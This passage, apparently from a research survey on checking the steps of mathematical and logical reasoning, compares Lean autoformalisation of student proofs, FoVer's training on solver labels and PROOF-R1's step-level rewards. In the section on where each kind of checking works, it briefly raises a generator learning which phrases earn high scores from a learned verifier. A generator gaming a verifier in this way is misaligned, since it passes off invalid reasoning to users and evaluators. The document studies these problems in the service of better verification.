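Translations of incorrect steps were about 11 times as likely to be unfaithful as translations of correct ones. The most common cause was an automatic correction. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't match. That product can't be expressed in Lean, so the language model keeps revising the statement until Lean accepts it, and the revision fixes the student's mistake. If the system approved all 22 unfaithfully translated steps,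 it missed as many as 20% of the incorrect steps overall, rather than 1%.

Showing students the translation reduced the harm. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations. In 11 cases they found their own mistake by noticing that the system had corrected it. In three other cases they overlooked an unfaithful translation, usually because the system had marked the step as verified and they were focusing on the steps with error messages.

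The third stage also caused problems, as the experts judged that only 63% of 97 error messages about individual steps accurately described what was wrong. Lean often fails on a small technical detail that the student considered too obvious to write down, and the message then describes that detail instead of the real flaw.

Guo and colleagues achieved these results on 14 questions that they knew in advance. They had prepared a library of proved lemmas for the expected solutions, and the system sometimes rejected valid steps that used a different approach. They expect stronger provers to reduce these false alarms but to have less effect on unfaithful translations. The experts followed the course's grading scheme, so they could mark a mathematically valid step incorrect if its level of detail didn't match the scheme.

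### Learning from formal labels

Another approach uses formal checkers only to produce training data. The trained verifier then works on ordinary language, without translation into a formal language. Kamoi and colleagues call their version FoVer.

Two small language models wrote formal solutions to logic problems and simple mathematical word problems. The solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle then labelled each step as correct or incorrect. The final dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them incorrect. They check each step separately, so a step that follows logically from an earlier mistake counts as correct, whereas Hard2Verify counts such a step as incorrect.

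Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on these labels and tested them on reasoning in ordinary language. On ProcessBench, the average AUROC rose from 67.4 to 77.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9 to 85.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In one problem, Sarah was at work from 11am to 2pm, but a step in the solution gave those hours as a time when she could have visited an art show. Training lowered the score of that step from 0.94 to 0.06.

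The improvement was smaller when the verifiers had to choose the best of seven solutions:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four datasets) | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Logic (two datasets) | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| NLI (two datasets) | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |

One of the NLI datasets is HANS, which tests whether a verifier mistakes shared words for entailment. Llama's score on HANS rose from 69.2 to 81.2 after training, which could mean that training on formal labels makes a verifier rely less on word overlap, but Qwen, which started at 84.4, gained only 1.6 points. A newer model, Qwen 3 4B, gained less than a point on average across five datasets, so the method may mostly correct weaknesses that stronger models don't have.

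Training on formal labels can also make a verifier too strict. One solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 where the exact value didn't matter, and training lowered the verifier's score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68. The rounded value is wrong under a proof checker's rules, but most readers would accept it.

Kamoi and colleagues suggest that the skill carries over because the verifier's output is always "correct" or "incorrect", whether its input is formulas or English. As *VeriBound* (2026) points out, they offer no theoretical analysis of why this works. That makes it hard to predict how well the method would work on kinds of reasoning less like the training problems.

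### PROOF-R1 and steps that a solver must confirm

A formal checker can also supervise a model while it learns to write proofs. Zhang, Mao and colleagues' *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) trains a model with a system called PROOF-R1, which requires each step to have three parts: the statements it uses, a conclusion, and the name of a logical rule. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows, and later steps can use it only if it does.

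Each step gets a reward of 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if the format is right but the conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step misapplies the named rule or makes no real progress, and 1 if it passes every check. The system also traces the final answer back through the steps it depends on and gives only those steps credit or blame for it, so a valid but irrelevant step gains nothing from a correct answer. This separates validity from usefulness, which LEAP's single score does not do.

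The benefit depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of steps with valid conclusions rose only from 67.6% to 70.2% on the main test set, ProverQA, while the share that also applied the named rule correctly rose from 18.9% to 41.2%. Training therefore helped this model name and apply rules much more than it helped it avoid invalid conclusions. Qwen3-8B reached 96.6% and 94.4% on the two measures, compared with 95.1% and 89.3% for the next best method.

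Results on FOLIO, a dataset not used in training, show that a model can answer correctly even when some of its reasoning steps are faulty. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 88.9% of the questions correctly, but only 64.5% of its steps passed the basic check. After training, it answered 90.9% correctly and 82.6% of its steps passed. The failure rates may overstate how many steps are faulty, because a step also fails if it cites an earlier conclusion that the solver rejected.

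Zhang, Mao and colleagues also compared the solver with GPT-5.5, which judged 2,000 steps without seeing the solver's verdicts. It accepted all 1,185 steps that the solver had found valid. Of the 772 that the solver had found invalid, it rejected 767, wrongly accepted two and was unsure about three.

This result covers both valid and invalid steps, whereas Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested only invalid steps in isolation. GPT-5.5 classified both kinds almost perfectly, though it too received each step as formulas with the premises listed.

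PROOF-R1 doesn't need to translate the premises, because each problem supplies them both in English and as logical formulas. Zhang, Mao and colleagues prove that if every step leading to the answer passes the solver's check, the answer follows from the premises. The proof assumes that the formulas match the English, so it gives no guarantee about translations a model produces itself.

Goals that can't be proved are also difficult to check formally. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given a set of premises. Lean checks the model's proofs of the statement and its opposite, but the argument that neither can be proved isn't formally checked. A failed search doesn't show that no proof exists, because the system may have missed one. A solver can settle some of these cases by finding a counterexample, but for many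 kinds of mathematics no general method is guaranteed to find one.

### Where each kind of checking works

The main argument for formal checking is that persuasive writing can't influence the verdict on a given formula. In one example from Zhang, Mao and colleagues, a model concludes that Alex lacks access because Alex isn't a manager, although the premises establish only that managers have access. The mistake sounds natural, and a learned verifier might accept it, particularly once a generator has learned which phrases earn high scores. A solver will reject it every time. Solvers are also very consistent. When the researchers rechecked almost 31,000 steps with a second solver, it agreed with the first on every one.

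That advantage is largest in fields where people already write precise definitions, such as mathematics and programming. LeanSide suggests that even undergraduate proofs, despite their omissions, can be formally checked if the system is given the problems in advance.

Learned verifiers are most useful for reasoning that is hard to translate into formulas, such as most of EntailmentBank's inferences. Zhang, Mao and colleagues note that their tests leave out, among other things, ambiguity, unstated background knowledge and context-dependent meaning. A learned verifier can at least give a score in such cases, while a formal checker often can't distinguish an invalid inference from a failed translation.

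In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to turn a public claim into one that can be checked. To check "unemployment is at a record low", someone must first choose a country, a measure of unemployment and a period for the record. The claim may be true under some choices and false under others, and logic alone doesn't determine which choice is right.

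The two methods can also work together, with a learned verifier checking whether each formula means the same as its sentence and a formal checker checking whether the conclusion follows. Comparing one sentence with one formula is a much smaller task than judging a whole proof. But the two can differ by as little as a missing transpose, so the learned verifier would need to be tested on silent corrections like the one LeanSide's translator made.
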